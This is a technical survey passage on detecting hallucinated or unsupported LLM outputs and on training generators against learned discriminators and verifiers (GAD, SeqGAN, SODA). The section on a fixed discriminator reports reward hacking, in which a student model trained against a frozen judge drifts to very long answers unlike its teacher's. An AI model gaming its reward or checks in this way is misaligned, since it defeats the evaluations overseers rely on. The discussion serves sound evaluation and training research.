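1. Choose a score that should be higher for invalid outputs, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the output and its source.
2. Collect known errors, score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what share of errors the detector may miss, and use that share to pick a threshold from the sorted list. The detector flags every output that scores at or above the threshold.
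4. Score a set of valid outputs and count how many the detector flags. Their share is the false positive rate.

Suppose there are 599 known errors and the detector may miss 5% of errors. The threshold is the 30th lowest score, because (599 + 1) × 0.05 = 30. A new error of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the 30 places below the threshold, which has a probability of 30/600, or 5%. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction. It works for any score, good or bad, whatever the distribution of the scores.

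The product is rarely a whole number. With 595 errors, it is 596 × 0.05 = 29.8. The 29th lowest score gives a miss rate of 29/596, or 4.9%, and the 30th gives 5.03%, so rounding down keeps the rate below 5%.

The 5% limit applies only if new errors resemble the calibration errors. It is an average over all errors, so a detector can catch every invented name, miss many wrong dates and still stay within the limit. The limit also covers only errors, so a detector that flags every output would meet it. The fourth step is therefore needed to determine whether the detector is useful.

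### When the threshold flags everything

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, ran this procedure on systems that answer from retrieved documents. His score is the average of three measures:

- the cosine distance between the answer and the closest document
- the lack of support for the answer's weakest sentence, according to a model trained to recognise entailment
- the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

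He allowed a miss rate of 5% and calibrated separately on each dataset:

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Errors caught | Valid outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Unsupported statements by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Mistakes in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

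Swapped answers are easy to catch because they belong to another question. They scored 0.493 on average, against 0.110 for valid answers, and the threshold was 0.474. On HaluEval, errors averaged 0.332 and valid answers 0.302, and the threshold had to drop to 0.060 to catch enough errors. A detector calibrated on swapped answers would use the 0.474 threshold and miss about 84% of the HaluEval errors, if their scores (standard deviation 0.14) follow a bell curve.

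Better embeddings did not help on HaluEval. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large flagged 100% of the valid answers, and a cross-encoder, which reads the two texts together, flagged 99%. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57%, which is still far too many for most uses.

Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini each document and answer and asked it whether the answer was faithful. This language-model judge flagged 7% of the valid answers (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%) but caught only 67% of the errors. A detector that catches fewer errors can use a higher threshold, which flags fewer valid answers, so the two methods should be compared at the same catch rate. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of valid answers at that rate, so the judge performed better on this dataset.

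The detector does worse than random flagging, which would flag valid and invalid answers at the same rate. It flags 78% of the valid answers and 67% of the errors. At the original threshold, every HaluEval answer that it accepted as close enough to its source was an error.

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real because ChatGPT wrote them, but *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers build such benchmarks, classes them as synthetic. It distinguishes natural errors, which a model makes while doing its normal task, from synthetic ones, which somebody creates on purpose. Semi-natural errors fall between the two, because a model makes them itself but under conditions that invite them, for example when researchers withhold the document it needs. ChatGPT was asked to produce the wrong answers in HaluEval, which were then filtered. RAGTruth contains natural errors,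 so the 88% result on it is better evidence of how detectors perform in use.

The 88% false positive rate is based on only 65 valid outputs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 94.5%. Some of the 65 may not be valid either. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many errors unmarked, and a detector that catches one of these is counted as wrong. But the detector's false positive rate would be acceptable only if most of the 65 outputs contained unmarked errors. The WikiBio figure is even less reliable, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves only about 19 valid ones.

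Sinha argues from WikiBio that detection by distance should get harder as models improve, because GPT-3 invented facts so wildly that its errors moved away from the source, while newer models make subtler mistakes that embeddings do not capture. He supports this by saying that the direction of the score is reversed on WikiBio, but his printed averages show errors scoring higher than valid texts on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). The conclusion may still be right, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in how the errors arose, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a better model.

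### Errors among the plausible answers

Why should distance fail at all? Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives an explanation based on contrastive training. He argues that it places texts with the same topic, vocabulary and sentence structure close to each other whether or not they are true. He sorts errors by where they lie relative to the plausible answers to a question:

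- Some answers ignore the source and stay close to the question. Marín detects these with a ratio: the angle between answer and question, divided by the angle between answer and source. An answer 60° from the question and 50° from the source has a ratio of 1.2, which suggests that it used the source. A ratio below 1 is suspicious.
- Some answers leave the plausible region altogether, for example by inventing an institution or a mechanism. Distance has a chance of catching these.
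- Some are wrong but lie among the plausible answers. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both names of large Australian cities and fit the question equally well. Distance should miss this error.

Part of this is true by definition, since an error counts as the Sydney kind only if its embedding lies among those of plausible answers. Testing is needed to find out how many real errors are of that kind.

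Marín tested this with 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. A non-expert answered each one from memory, without looking anything up, and Marín paired the result with a verified answer of similar length (within 20%). He also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, and took 500 pairs from HaluEval. He counted a pair as detected if the right answer was more similar to the question than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. These are the ranges over four embedding models:

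| Wrong answers | Pairs detected | Similarity between right and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Written by a person from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Written by Claude on request | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

The last column suggests that HaluEval is easy because its right and wrong answers are very different texts, probably in form as well as content, while the other two sets contain close matches. Marín thinks instead that text written under an instruction to be wrong carries traces of that instruction. His own data are evidence against this, since Claude had the same kind of instruction and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's.

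Detection also depended on the subject. In fields where answers follow a fixed template, such as technical specifications, Marín detected 56.9% of the human errors, barely more than by guessing. One wrong answer said that the GROUP BY command in SQL, a database language, splits a query across several machines, when it actually groups rows that share a value. The answer still read like database documentation. In fields that call for general knowledge, he detected 87.8%. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described protein folding instead of cutting DNA, which introduced different vocabulary.

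The clearest failure came on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each with a true answer and a popular misconception. Marín reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen valid output. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, which means false answers tended to score better than true ones. An entailment model did worse, at 0.311. Reversing the cosine score would raise its AUROC to 0.635, but the reversed score would be unsuitable for deployment because it would penalise answers for being relevant to the question.

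He also tested direction instead of distance, averaging the direction from question to answer over a set of verified question-answer pairs and measuring how closely a new answer follows that average. On 900 claims checked by experts, this method scored 0.243 higher than an entailment model that did no better than chance. It scored 0.131 lower than the entailment model on WikiBio and reached only 0.535 on TruthfulQA. Direction may help detect invented content, but it does not solve the Sydney problem.

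### Two opposite results on HaluEval

On HaluEval, Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for cosine similarity, but Sinha finds that embeddings flag every valid answer in the same benchmark as wrong. The studies differ in three obvious ways, none of which fully explains the conflicting results.

Marín's detection rates of 88 to 97% come from comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which needs no threshold. Sinha needs one threshold for all questions, which is much harder. But AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so pairing answers by question does not explain the AUROC of 0.941.

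They also differ in operating point, meaning the threshold at which a detector runs. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while Sinha fixed his to catch about 95% of errors. If valid and invalid outputs both have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, AUROC translates into false positives as follows:

| AUROC | Valid outputs flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% |
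| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.941 would mean flagging about 29% of valid outputs, or as many as 100% if the scores were less regular. For example, suppose 5.5% of the errors score lower than every valid output and the rest score higher than every valid output. The AUROC is then 0.945, but catching just over 94.5% of the errors requires flagging every valid output. Sinha's other measurements, however, rule out an AUROC of 0.941. His score flags about 78% of valid answers when it catches 67% of errors, and 90% when it catches 81%, so its AUROC cannot be above about 0.71.

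That leaves the score. Marín compares the answer with the question, and Sinha compares it with the document. This looks like the answer, but Marín's own averages suggest that documents should have worked as well. His wrong HaluEval answers lay further from the question than the right ones, and their ratio of question angle to source angle was lower (0.91 against 1.18). Both can hold only if the wrong answers also lay further from the source. (This fits badly with his reading of the ratio, on which the wrong answers stay close to the question.)

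The remaining differences are in the data. Marín used the question-answering part of HaluEval, while Sinha describes his examples only as ChatGPT's errors paired with correct answers. Both studies are small and have a single author. Running both scores on the same answers would settle the matter.

The dispute matters less than it seems, because HaluEval is a poor test for either side. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a control that only compares the wording of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer. Sinha and Marín agree that embedding distance is a weak detector of both RAGTruth's natural errors and the human-made ones.

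### Training a detector on labelled outputs

Plain embedding distance uses an encoder that was not trained to recognise errors. A detector can instead be trained on outputs labelled as valid or invalid, and it can use a language model's hidden representations, which contain far more detail than one sentence embedding. Hidden representations may separate errors better even without labels. In *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden representations of prompts with those of responses and found that unfaithful responses lie further from their prompts than faithful ones do.

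Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels in a contrastive loss. He ran each statement through GPT-2 and through a sentence encoder, then trained two small networks to map the results into one shared space. With s for the cosine similarity between the two, the loss is

(1 − s)² for a true statement

max(0, s + 0.2)² for a false one

A true statement at s = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a false one at s = 0.1 has a loss of 0.09. Mir calls the sentence encoder a "truth encoder", but it encodes the statement being judged and has no access to the facts, so the detector learns about truth only from the labels.

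Mir's detector had an AUROC of 0.959 on a mixture of TruthfulQA and made-up pairs of true and false statements, such as water boiling at 100°C and at 150°C. That figure is doubtful because Mir reports it for all 1,000 examples, including the 800 he used to train the networks, and his account of the training gives a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73. A detector can also score well on TruthfulQA by picking up on style. A simple classifier that Marín trained on the dataset's sentence embeddings reached 0.731, which he attributes to the true answers being longer and more cautious than the false ones. A detector that relies on cautious wording will accept errors that are carefully worded and flag true statements that are blunt.

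Larger tests of hidden representations give stronger support. Most use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden representations without changing the model. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. On 5,000 test answers, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.858, while cosine similarity between sentence embeddings reached 0.411. Reversing the direction of the cosine score would raise its AUROC to only 0.589. However, another language model labeled the answers, so the probe learned to predict that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

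The best evidence so far uses human labels and natural errors. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a separate "observer" model read the source, the question and the finished answer. The detector then works in three steps:

1. It takes the observer's hidden representations from a middle layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer.
2. It reduces this average to 512 numbers.
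3. A logistic regression turns those numbers into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

Because the observer did not write the answer, one probe can judge any generator, including closed ones. Rathmayr and colleagues trained it on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against a source | 0.663 |
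| The observer, asked directly | 0.418–0.728 |
| LettuceDetect, trained to mark unsupported words | 0.864 |
| Probe on the observer | 0.879–0.894 |
| Best probe combined with LettuceDetect | 0.924 |

The ranges cover four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each observer's hidden representations contained information that was missing from its direct answer. This does not contradict Sinha's good result with a judge, because GPT-4o-mini is a different model and Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt. Better prompts might raise the scores for direct questions.

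They also checked whether the best probe was mostly detecting response length. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664 on the same test. When they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success. They did not isolate the effects of other stylistic features.

These detectors still flag many valid outputs. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.894 would have to flag about 45% of valid outputs to catch 95% of errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.924 would have to flag about 35%. Both rates would be lower than the 88% Sinha measured for embeddings on the same benchmark, but few people would tolerate them in a product.

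Pooling the results also makes them look better. Error rates in RAGTruth range from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a detector can improve its pooled score by identifying the kind of response. When the six generators were scored separately, the best probe averaged 0.857. The default threshold failed on the two generators with error rates near 10%. The probe's F1, which combines the share of errors caught and the share of flags that are correct, was about 0.40 on those two, compared with 0.76 overall.

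### Larger comparisons and new datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detectors on six datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. Four of the datasets put both the right and the wrong answer into the prompt, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in wording. When they reran their own probe on HaluEval with freely written answers, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

On HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe and an older one called SAPLMA both scored 0.91. These scores may overstate how well the probes detect wrong answers, because the wording control scored 0.77 there and Marín lists HaluBench among the benchmarks with deliberately generated errors, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely written. On RAGTruth, the same two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored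 between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

Probes scored 0.47 in one study and 0.89 in another on the same benchmark, probably because the studies used different amounts of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, and their probe had 49,164 input features. With so many features and so few examples, a classifier can easily memorise its training set. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this problem even with 15,090 examples. Without the reduction to 512 numbers and with default settings, their probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test.

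A third study, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), supports the more favourable view. It ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, giving every detector the same generated answers. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Across the whole benchmark, probes trained on labels were often the strongest, but no type of detector was best everywhere, and access to hidden representations did not guarantee a better result. Errors in tool use were comparatively easy to detect, with SAPLMA reaching 0.93 for one model. On summarisation, no detector scored above 0.70 with any of the four models. None of the 16 detectors measures the plain embedding distance between an answer and its source, so the comparison does not settle the dispute between Sinha and Marín.

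Li and colleagues also split each dataset into training and test parts, so their results don't show how well the probes work on new kinds of data. Studies that tested this mostly found that probes transferred poorly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth or on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on the other. Both simple probes and leading methods did little better than guessing. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe on HaluBench and tested it on RAGTruth, it scored 0.52.

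Rathmayr and colleagues had more success. Their probes trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, though the wording control suggests that these errors are easy to spot. On HaluEval's summaries the probes scored only 0.64 to 0.70, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. When they left one of the six generators out of training, the AUROC on its responses changed by no more than about 0.02 to 0.03. Probes seem to transfer better to a new generator than to a new kind of task, at least among these six generators, which all date from 2023.

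### A protocol for judging a detector

Before trusting a detector, a tester should do the following:

1. Collect natural errors. Let the generator do its real task, then have people label the outputs against a written standard. Synthetic errors are useful for finding out which kinds a detector misses, but their results belong in a separate table.
2. Check the labels. Have a second person look at a sample of the "valid" outputs that the detector flags, since some may be errors that the first annotator missed.
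3. Match valid and invalid outputs for length and style. Then test a detector that sees only length and another that sees only wording. If either comes close to the real detector, the test measures style.
4. Include errors of the Sydney kind, which change one name, date or negation and leave the rest of the answer alone. Report the catch rate for each kind of error, because the average can hide a kind that the detector always misses.
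5. Hold out whole domains and at least one generator. A random split of one dataset does not show what happens when the topic or the task changes.
6. Calibrate the threshold on one set of errors and measure on another. State the share of errors caught together with the share of valid outputs flagged. An AUROC alone is not enough.
7. Use enough valid outputs. Even with no false positives at all, it takes about 300 valid outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.
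8. Work out what the rates mean for the expected share of errors. GPT-4 made unsupported statements in 9.3% of its RAGTruth responses. In 1,000 such responses, a detector that catches 67% of errors and flags 7% of valid outputs would raise about 126 alarms, and half of them would be false.

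## Training a generator against a learned discriminator or verifier

The detectors tested so far judge an output after the generator has written it. A learned judge can also score the generator's texts during training, with high scores rewarded. This demands more of the judge than detection does, because training reinforces any text that scores well, including texts the judge overrates.

### The game and its ideal end point

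In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the judge is a discriminator, which estimates the probability D(z) that a text z is a reference text. The discriminator D and the generator G train against each other on one objective, which Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, give as

min_G max_D E_reference[log D(z)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(z))]

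For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(z) = p_ref(z) / (p_ref(z) + p_gen(z))

If a sentence makes up 3% of the reference texts and 1% of the generated ones, the best discriminator, D*, outputs 0.75 for it, and the generator can lower the objective by writing that sentence more often. Against D*, the objective is lowest only when the two distributions are identical, and D* then outputs 0.5 for every text.

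The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is always optimal. Real training alternates between small updates to the two models, and the theorem does not establish whether this converges.

### Why sampled tokens block the gradient

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes through the image into the generator and guides small changes to its output, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that this fails for text because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to a slight change in another token.

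They got round this with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score as the reward. For a sampled text y with reward R(y), the policy gradient is

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇ log p(y) ]

The formula uses the derivative of the generator's log-probability but only the value of the reward, so no gradient has to pass through the sampled tokens.

SeqGAN's discriminator scores only finished texts, so its score doesn't show how much each token contributed. To judge the token "long" after "I took a", the generator completes the sentence several times and the discriminator scores each completion. If three completions score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, "long" gets the average, 0.7, as its reward.

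Yu and colleagues first trained the generator on next-token prediction, then alternated between updating it with rewards from the discriminator and retraining the discriminator on fresh samples. They reported clear gains over ordinary training on artificial data and on poems, speeches and music.

### What the early results left out

The artificial data came from a fixed neural network, so researchers could compute how probable each generated text was under the true distribution. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can easily do well on this measure. They lowered an ordinary model's sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Sampling temperature is the number that divides the next-token scores before the softmax, and is unrelated to the temperature in a contrastive loss.

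| Model | Negative log-likelihood under the true distribution (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later text GAN | 7.04 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model in the last row writes the same sequence over and over, so the measure takes no account of variety.

Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal levels of diversity. The ordinary model did better than the GANs throughout. On news text, for example, an ordinary model at temperature 0.8 scored 0.32 on BLEU-5, where higher is better, and LeakGAN scored 0.27. The ordinary model's outputs were also more varied. It scored 0.41 on Self-BLEU-5, which measures overlap among a model's outputs, and LeakGAN scored 0.51.

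The comparison favored the GANs. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN with the best ideas from earlier papers and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the ordinary model. The best of these had small learning rates and long ordinary pretraining, so they differed little from an ordinary model. The entropy of the generator's output also dropped as soon as adversarial training began, which suggests that lowering the temperature would have produced much of the apparent gain in quality without adversarial training.

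Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah reached the same conclusion in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019). De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues narrowed the gap in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019). Their GAN scored slightly better than an ordinary model on one measure of quality and diversity, but the ordinary model's samples appeared more diverse on another measure.

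### GAD: rewarding a student for resembling its teacher

The idea returned in November 2025 as a way to copy a strong model. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model corrects text that the student wrote. This normally requires the teacher's token probabilities, which companies rarely release. Without them, developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which brings back teacher forcing and exposure bias.

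Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replace the missing probabilities with a discriminator. Their method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one score, D, for a prompt and an answer. Its loss is

L_D = −log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

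where σ is the same function as in DPO. With scores of 2 for the teacher and 1 for the student, the loss is 0.31. If the discriminator widens the gap to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. This has the same form as the DPO loss, but here it trains a separate scoring model, and the student's objective is simply to raise the expected value of D for its own answers.

Training runs as follows:

1. For one pass over the data, the student learns from the teacher's answers by ordinary fine-tuning, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
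2. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
3. An algorithm called GRPO turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative ones less likely.
4. The discriminator takes a training step on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes over the data.

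The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o judged the students on held-out prompts. A score of 50 meant the answers were as good as GPT-4o's own. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD | Tokens per answer, before and after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 → 438 |
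| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 → 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 → 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 → 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 → 395 |

GAD also did better on three sets of prompts from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made the students worse. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

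After training, the 14-billion-parameter student wrote answers a third longer than its teacher's (last column), so some of the gain may reflect a judge's preference for detail. Later reruns by other groups found smaller benefits. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and used three judges. Averaged over four test sets, GAD led fine-tuning by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the judge.

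The student and discriminator have to be well matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly less than with fine-tuning alone. The smallest student did worse with a larger discriminator, scoring 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one and 48.9 with one of its own size.

### What happens if the discriminator stays fixed

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator as the reward. They fine-tuned a student, trained the discriminator on the student's answers for two passes, and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

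This kind of failure is called reward hacking. The frozen discriminator was trained only on the teacher's answers and those of one early student. None of these were 1,300 tokens long, so its training had not lowered the scores of answers of that length. An updated discriminator is trained on such answers as negative examples as soon as the student starts producing them, which lowers their scores.

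Any fixed judge, including the trained detectors that did well on RAGTruth, has this weakness when a generator trains against it. A good score on a fixed test set does not show that a detector would remain accurate when used as a reward.

### Persistent negatives and other repairs

Updating the discriminator creates a different problem, because the reward now changes with every step. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal discriminator score under GAD's loss is

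D*(x, y) = log( p_teacher(y|x) / p_negative(y|x) ) + c(x)

where p_negative is the distribution of the student answers used as negatives and c(x) depends only on the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. A then scores log 16, or 2.77, higher than B. If recent versions of the student gave A and B equally often, and half the negatives come from them, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The order is the same, but the reward depends less on what the student happens to be doing at the moment.

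Ma and colleagues' method keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draws half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from fresh answers. The method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets. The average gain for each pairing of student and judge was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. The combinations share prompts and training runs, so they are far from 24 independent tests, but Ma and colleagues trained each version three times. The pool holds comparisons from only about the last 16 steps, so it smooths out short swings but cannot preserve mistakes from early in training.

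Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a mismatch between how GAD trains its student and its discriminator. The student learns from differences between the scores of its eight answers, but the discriminator's loss favours giving them all the same score. If the teacher's answer scores 2, the average loss is 0.41 when two student answers score 0 and 2, but 0.31 when both score 1.

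GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1.00 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, even though a little noise can reverse the order of the closer pair. Throughout training in a GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread.

Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. They also raise the standardised scores to the power 1.5, keeping their signs, which widens the larger gaps. The share of groups with a very low spread fell below 2%, and all the remaining ones consisted of eight identical answers. With Qwen2.5-3B, the method scored 50.2, compared with 48.4 for GAD, and used about 0.1% more computation. The penalty could also spread out the scores of eight different but equally good answers, and the student would then learn from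 meaningless differences.

### Does the discriminator earn its cost?

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar results without a discriminator. They collected one answer per prompt from the untrained student, fine-tuned the student briefly on the teacher's answers, and then ran DPO with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's old answer as rejected. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. For a 7-billion-parameter student, it took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

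The GAD scores in this comparison come from Ye and colleagues' paper, so a small difference in how GPT-4o judged could account for part of the lead, but the time saved is too large to explain away. Chen and colleagues also tried refreshing the rejected answers during training, which should have helped if up-to-date negatives were what mattered. Instead, the Qwen2.5-3B student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 with a refresh at step 100, and to 47.8 at step 200. Chen and colleagues explain that by then the student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. They expect the same problem with large students that start close to the teacher.

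Neither Ma and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues compared their improved versions with this method, so it is still unclear whether adversarial distillation is worth the effort for chat.

### Resembling a reference is different from being correct

Ma and colleagues' formula for the ideal score doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct. If the teacher gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, while the student gives them 30% and 70% of the time, the wrong answer's ideal score is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and the right answer's is log(0.4/0.7) = −0.56, so training pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

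Even with a good teacher, the easiest differences for a discriminator to learn may be stylistic. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several text-only rewards on competition mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a version of GPT-5.2. On the AIME24 competition problems, the student solved 24.2% before training and 27.5% after GAD. It reached 61.6% with OVD, in which the teacher grades the student's answers directly.

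Hong and colleagues' own method reached 65.0%. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then checks each student answer against these criteria, with authorship hidden. In one example, an answer that met criteria worth 17 of 22 points got a reward of 0.77, and an answer with an invented derivation got 0.23. But simple grading had already achieved most of the improvement over GAD, so the improvement apparently came mainly from judging quality instead of authorship.

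They also measured how well two signals separate right from wrong AIME24 answers. The criteria had an AUROC of 0.90. The probability that a teacher model gave to an answer had an AUROC of 0.35, so wrong answers tended to look more like the teacher's writing than right ones did. (This was not a test of GAD's discriminator, but both signals measure resemblance.)

A GAD discriminator is poorly suited to detecting invalid outputs. It learns to recognise the student's outputs, and the unknown term c(x) means no single cut-off works for all prompts, as with DPO's implied reward.

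### One model as generator and discriminator

Resemblance is more useful when the reference texts are known to be correct. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and programming tasks (MBPP), using the same model in both roles. As generator, the model sees four real examples and writes a new problem with its solution. As discriminator, it reads an example and answers "Real" or "Fake", and its score is

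D(z) = p(Real) / (p(Real) + p(Fake))

If the two words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75. While the model is trained in one role, a frozen copy of it fills the other, so the model can't improve its score as generator by becoming a worse discriminator.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Fine-tuning on the real examples | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
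| Discriminator role only | 69.83 | 49.24 | 73.15 |
| Generator role only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
| Both roles, one model | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |
| Both roles, two models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points, so only the gain on GSM8K clearly exceeds that of fine-tuning on real examples alone.

The adversarial game never came close to its ideal end point. Before training, real and generated examples both scored about 0.99 on average. After one round, real examples scored above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. Generated examples still differed in score, and Wu and colleagues kept training effective by standardising the rewards within each batch.

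They report no loss of variety, although 28% of the generated mathematics problems began with "Q: A bakery". Only 1.25% began with "Q: A bakery makes cupcakes", so the texts did diverge after the shared opening. The untrained model's output was similarly repetitive, which is decent evidence that training did not cause the repetition, but the trained model's problems were still not very varied.

Wu and colleagues also used the discriminator score to filter synthetic data. They kept the top-scoring eighth of the generated problems and added them to the real ones to train a smaller model. With four times as many synthetic problems as real ones, the smaller model scored 59.7 on GSM8K, compared with 57.2 with real data only. Adding unfiltered problems from the untrained generator instead lowered the score to 54.3.

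### Training a solver and a verifier together

A verifier judges whether an output is correct. For code and mathematics, its training labels can come from running tests or checking the final answer, so they do not depend on a reference writer's style.

Learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to verify solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then had the models judge solutions written by another model:

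| Model | Before | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the largest model, training to solve helped almost as much, so the two skills may be separate mostly in small models.

Training to verify helped with solving. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after learning only to verify and 38.9% after learning to solve. The verify-only version used about a quarter as many tokens.

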